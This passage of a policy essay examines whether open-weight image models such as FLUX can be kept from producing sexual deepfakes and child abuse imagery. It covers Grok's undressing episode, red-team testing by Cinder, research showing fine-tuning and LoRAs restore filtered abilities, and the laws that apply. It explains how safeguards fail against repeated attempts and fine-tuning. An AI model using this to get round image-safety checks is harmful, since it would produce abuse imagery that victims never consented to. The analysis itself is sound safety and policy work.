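The second Grok episode was much more harmful, and it did not involve FLUX. xAI, which develops Grok, had replaced FLUX with its own closed model in December 2024. A year later, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs on X, and the chatbot often posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, a figure that Cui and colleagues cite. The group extrapolated from a sample and counted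 images of people in underwear or swimwear, so many of the images were less explicit than those on the forum.

Still, the estimate for Grok works out at more than 270,000 images a day, while Cui and colleagues found about 590 items a day on the forum they studied. Grok required no technical skill, was free to many users, and was built into a social network full of other people's photographs. Keeping a model's weights private does little to prevent such images if the company running the model lets users make them.

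In January 2026, after regulators in several countries had intervened, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers and then announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. X could apply those limits to every user of its service at once, whereas BFL cannot impose such limits on downloaded copies of FLUX.

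## Whether safeguards can work when weights cannot be recalled

The main safety argument against open weights is that a developer gives up, for good, the power to restrict a model for all its users at once, as X did with Grok. It goes like this:

1. People keep copies of published weights, and the developer cannot delete them.
2. Anyone with a copy can run it without its filters.
3. Fine-tuning can undo the safeguards built into the weights.
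4. So a developer that publishes a model and later finds it easy to misuse cannot correct the mistake.

Even a model that is released carefully and passes every test at the time might become dangerous once somebody fine-tunes it.

### What happens after a withdrawal

After finding abuse images in LAION-5B, David Thiel called for withdrawing models trained on the dataset that could still produce CSAM. In August 2024 the New York company Runway removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from its Hugging Face page. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Volunteers soon posted a copy on the same site. In November 2025, when the model was about three years old, Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads of that copy. Many of those downloads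 were surely for lawful purposes, but the withdrawal didn't end the model's use.

People also keep copies for ordinary reasons. The software project Beenga publishes an exact copy of FLUX.2 [klein] 4B so it can rebuild its product if BFL moves or withdraws the original.

Adapted models are just as hard to remove. Cui and colleagues found that forum users had shared 1,451 explicitly sexual models, 98.7% of them through a single archive of models that other sites had taken down. The original hosts had at least once deleted 63% of the models shared through the archive, yet people could still download them. The researchers counted only working links, which excludes models that had disappeared completely, so the 63% doesn't show how often deleted models remain available.

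The developer therefore has to find problems before releasing the weights, though this doesn't make every release a mistake. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, recommend releasing models in stages. A developer can first offer a model, and even a fine-tuning service, on its own servers and study how people misuse it while it can still be fixed. This would probably catch casual misuse better than the worst kind, since committed offenders tend to avoid hosted services.

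### BFL's safeguards and the Cinder tests

BFL replies that no single safeguard prevents all misuse, but several layers together can prevent widespread misuse. It filters its training data, supplies output filters, and fine-tunes each model to suppress abusive images, whether a user asks for them with a text prompt or uploads a photograph. After release, BFL looks for signs of misuse, asks websites to take down offending models and may ban users. On its own service, it also runs filters, labels images as AI-generated and has a reporting arrangement with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

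Only the data filtering and the suppression training are built into the weights. Someone running FLUX offline can ignore the rest.

BFL strengthened its data filtering in March 2025 by joining the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which gave it a list of more than 2.7 million hashes of known abuse images, according to the IWF's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025). BFL had released FLUX.1 about seven months earlier, so the membership can't have helped with the first FLUX models, though BFL may have used other lists for them.

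The best evidence for the safeguards comes from Cinder's tests of FLUX.2. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, including direct and disguised requests for CSAM and NCII and requests to alter or combine uploaded photographs, and human reviewers classified the results. BFL reported that its five open-weight FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, and that its suppression training had cut vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.

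According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the company did further safety training in response to the outside tests and then commissioned a final test. That is good practice, but if the final test resembled the earlier ones, its score may overstate how well the models resist new kinds of attack.

BFL paid for the evaluation and published the results itself. It gave only failure rates relative to the worst performer, Hunyuan Image 3.0, which don't show how safe any model is in absolute terms. A model ten times better than Hunyuan would fail on 5% of prompts if Hunyuan failed on half of them, but on 0.1% if Hunyuan failed on 1%. The comparison with existing models is still useful for judging marginal risk.

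A more serious gap is that the evaluation did not measure what happens after fine-tuning. BFL acknowledged this and said it expected its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing needed to make a model unsafe. That is plausible, but the company gave no measurements to support it, and people often fine-tune models with LoRAs to make deepfakes of a particular person. Kamachee and colleagues checked what the developers of ten popular open-weight video models had reported about safety. None of those developers mentioned testing for sexual content after fine-tuning either, and BFL has disclosed more than most of them.

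The Cinder results also apply only to FLUX.2. FLUX 3 Image Klein is a newer model, and Black Forest Labs promotes its base version as "built for fine-tuning". The evaluations BFL highlighted at its launch ranked image quality and speed. Anyone judging its safety needs tests of that model, preferably including some done after fine-tuning.

### What a lower failure rate achieves

An example with invented rates shows what a tenfold improvement might mean to someone misusing a model. If each attempt has the same probability r of producing a forbidden image, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such image in n attempts is

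1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 1 attempt in 10 gets past the safeguards, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one forbidden image, which takes about three minutes at nine seconds an image. If 1 in 100 gets through, the same chance takes 230 attempts, or about 35 minutes.

The longer wait may put off someone acting on impulse, but it won't stop a person who can leave a computer running overnight. The operator of a hosted service could notice the repeated attempts and close the account long before the 230th, but nobody is watching a home computer. Real attempts also aren't independent. Users learn which prompts work and share them, which makes misuse easier than the formula suggests, while some requests may fail however often a user repeats them.

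### Casual and determined misuse

Two recent studies appear to disagree about whether filtering training data protects an open-weight model. Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion by counting the adapted versions of each that users of a large model-sharing site had tagged as sexual.

| Generation | Sexual images in training data | Versions tagged sexual | Sexual versions per 100 others |
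|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

The drop in sexual versions, from 37,075 for 1.x to 186 for 2.x, exaggerates the effect of filtering, because most of it reflects how few people adapted 2.x for any purpose. The ratios imply that the site had roughly 75,700 non-sexual versions of 1.x and 930 of 2.x. Sexual versions fell about 200-fold, while all others fell about 80-fold.

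Filtering may have made Stable Diffusion 2.x unpopular. Users complained that it was bad at sexual content, but also about how it handled celebrities and artists. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or users' preferences may have contributed. They also infer that Stability AI went back to training on sexual images with SDXL, after the backlash. If so, a developer that filters its data has reason to fear losing users to one that doesn't.

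Filtering training data doesn't always work either. Alibaba said it had removed inappropriate content from the training data of a video model, but that model's family accounted for two-thirds of the sexual videos that Cui and colleagues collected. Alibaba gave few details of its method, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users later trained the model to produce sexual content.

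Some child-safety organisations recommend a different kind of filtering, which removes pictures of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content so that a model cannot combine the two. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They couldn't legally or ethically use CSAM, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They trained models from scratch on two sets of captioned pictures, with and without automated filtering of children, and asked people to judge the results.

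The best automated detector the researchers tried found 94% of the children in a test set. At that rate, a developer filtering billions of pictures would miss millions of children. Filtering made the substitute image harder to produce, but no more than 12 attempts were needed for a 95% chance of success. After brief fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered models, although some differences remained in how the children looked. The researchers concluded that current filtering of this kind offers "no protection to open-weight models".

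They then tested whether a perfect filter would do better. Sprigatito, a Pokémon character, first appeared after an early version of Stable Diffusion was trained, so the model's training data was already perfectly filtered of it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After fine-tuning, 87 out of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. When they scrambled the name to rule out help from "gatito", Spanish for kitten, 85 out of 100 did.

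Creţu and colleagues point out that the substitute is much simpler than CSAM. They also removed children from the data, whereas BFL removes pornography. So the study doesn't measure how well FLUX's filtering works, but the Sprigatito test gives good reason to doubt that any data filter alone can withstand fine-tuning.

Both studies can be right, because Kamachee and colleagues counted what people chose to do with a model, while Creţu and colleagues measured what someone willing to fine-tune it could do. Filtering adds work that a determined user will do, though many casual users will give up or go elsewhere.

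However, once a determined user trains and shares a LoRA that restores a missing ability, everyone else only has to download a small file. How long filtering deters casual misuse therefore depends partly on whether websites let such files circulate. Researchers are also trying to make fine-tuning harder. Most current methods for removing an ability are brittle, but one method described by Kamachee and colleagues withstood up to 2,500 training steps on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless ones.

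### If harmful models already exist

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on a new model achieve nothing because anyone who wants to make abusive images can use an old one. They argue that small obstacles matter because many people who make non-consensual intimate images are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research on digital piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find it. They add that the first widely available models shape the habits and tools of the communities that form around them.

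The piracy comparison supports the general point that inconvenience changes behaviour, but it's imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while there is no lawful substitute for a sexual image of a classmate. Some people will give up and others will look harder. The history of Stable Diffusion 2.x is inconclusive too, since many users kept using 1.x. Filtering kept 2.x from becoming a popular tool for sexual images, but it may not have reduced the total number made.

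The reply is also much weaker for CSAM. Creţu and colleagues warn that people who make it are highly motivated, already break the law, and may share costs or wait days for a result. An extra hour of work is unlikely to deter them.

The objection is most convincing when a new model does little that older ones can't, and less so when it produces better likenesses, edits photographs more easily or runs on cheaper hardware. FLUX 3 Image Klein can edit photographs, accepts up to ten reference images and runs on smaller graphics cards than its predecessor. Those features are useful to businesses such as furniture shops, but they are also a reason to test the model's safeguards afresh rather than point to what was already available.

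### What hosts can do

BFL expects websites that host models to help by removing harmful adaptations, but these sites have a mixed record. In spring 2025, a large model-sharing site banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Users then uploaded 5,000 of the banned models to another host, 404 Media reported. The second host's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but according to Kamachee and colleagues, it left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

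Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, because deletion often comes too late. Checking uploads in advance is difficult, however, when an uploader can give a harmful model an innocent name. Deletion still limits casual access, since a model available only in an obscure archive will reach fewer casual users than one on a popular site.

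### Whom the law binds

Most US state laws on non-consensual intimate imagery do not target developers or hosts. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) reviewed 63 of these laws in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* and found that only five explicitly covered technology companies or tools. Most punish the individuals who make, request or share the images. British and European rules also divide responsibility among several groups.

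| Law or proposal | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Users | Making or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025 | Users, developers and suppliers of specialised tools | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create CSAM |
| EU directive on violence against women (2024) | Users, through national laws due by June 2027 | Making and publicly sharing sexual deepfakes without consent |
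| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers | Documentation, copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Users and platforms that host images | Sharing NCII; platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours |
| Arkansas Act 827 (2025) | Developers and providers | Image generators without reasonable safeguards that people have used to make deepfakes |
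| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | Operators of apps, websites and other services | Letting users "nudify" pictures of people |

The British bill's phrase "made or adapted" to create CSAM would cover a LoRA trained for that purpose, but not an ordinary copy of FLUX. The offence could therefore apply to the person who trains or shares such a LoRA without making BFL liable for publishing the base model. In December 2025 the British government also announced a ban on nudification tools, aimed at those who create and supply them.

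In March 2026, the European Parliament and the EU member states' governments each backed an amendment to the AI Act that would prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The ban targets companies that supply or run such systems and anyone who uses them to make such material.

The AI Act also has an exemption for open-source models, but it matters less to this debate than its name suggests. It spares developers some of the documentation duties for general-purpose models if the licence lets anyone use, change and distribute the model. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as Black Forest Labs (2026) did for FLUX 3.

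FLUX.2 [klein] 4B should qualify for the exemption, if it counts as a general-purpose model at all, because Apache 2.0 gives users those freedoms. FLUX.2 [klein] 9B should not, because Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* allows only non-commercial, non-production use. FLUX.2 [dev] should fail for the same reason, since the European Open Source AI Index lists it under an earlier version of that licence. Whether FLUX 3 Image Klein qualifies depends on the terms of its Kommunity License. The exemption mostly lifts paperwork duties, so losing it would not in itself oblige BFL to make a model harder to misuse.

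The TAKE IT DOWN Act, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, has required platforms to remove reported images since May 2026. It applies to the images but not to the models that produce them, so a victim can have a picture taken down while the LoRA that made it stays online. Minnesota's law applies to the services that make the images, but Ding and colleagues read it as leaving out the underlying models.

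Arkansas comes closest to regulating BFL's decision to publish its weights. Its attorney general can sue a developer if someone uses its image generator to make a deepfake covered by the act and the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards" against it. The passage that Kamachee and colleagues quote doesn't define the term. BFL could point to its data filtering, its suppression training and the Cinder results. The state could reply that BFL knew users could remove the output filter and released the weights without measuring how easily fine-tuning would undo the other safeguards.
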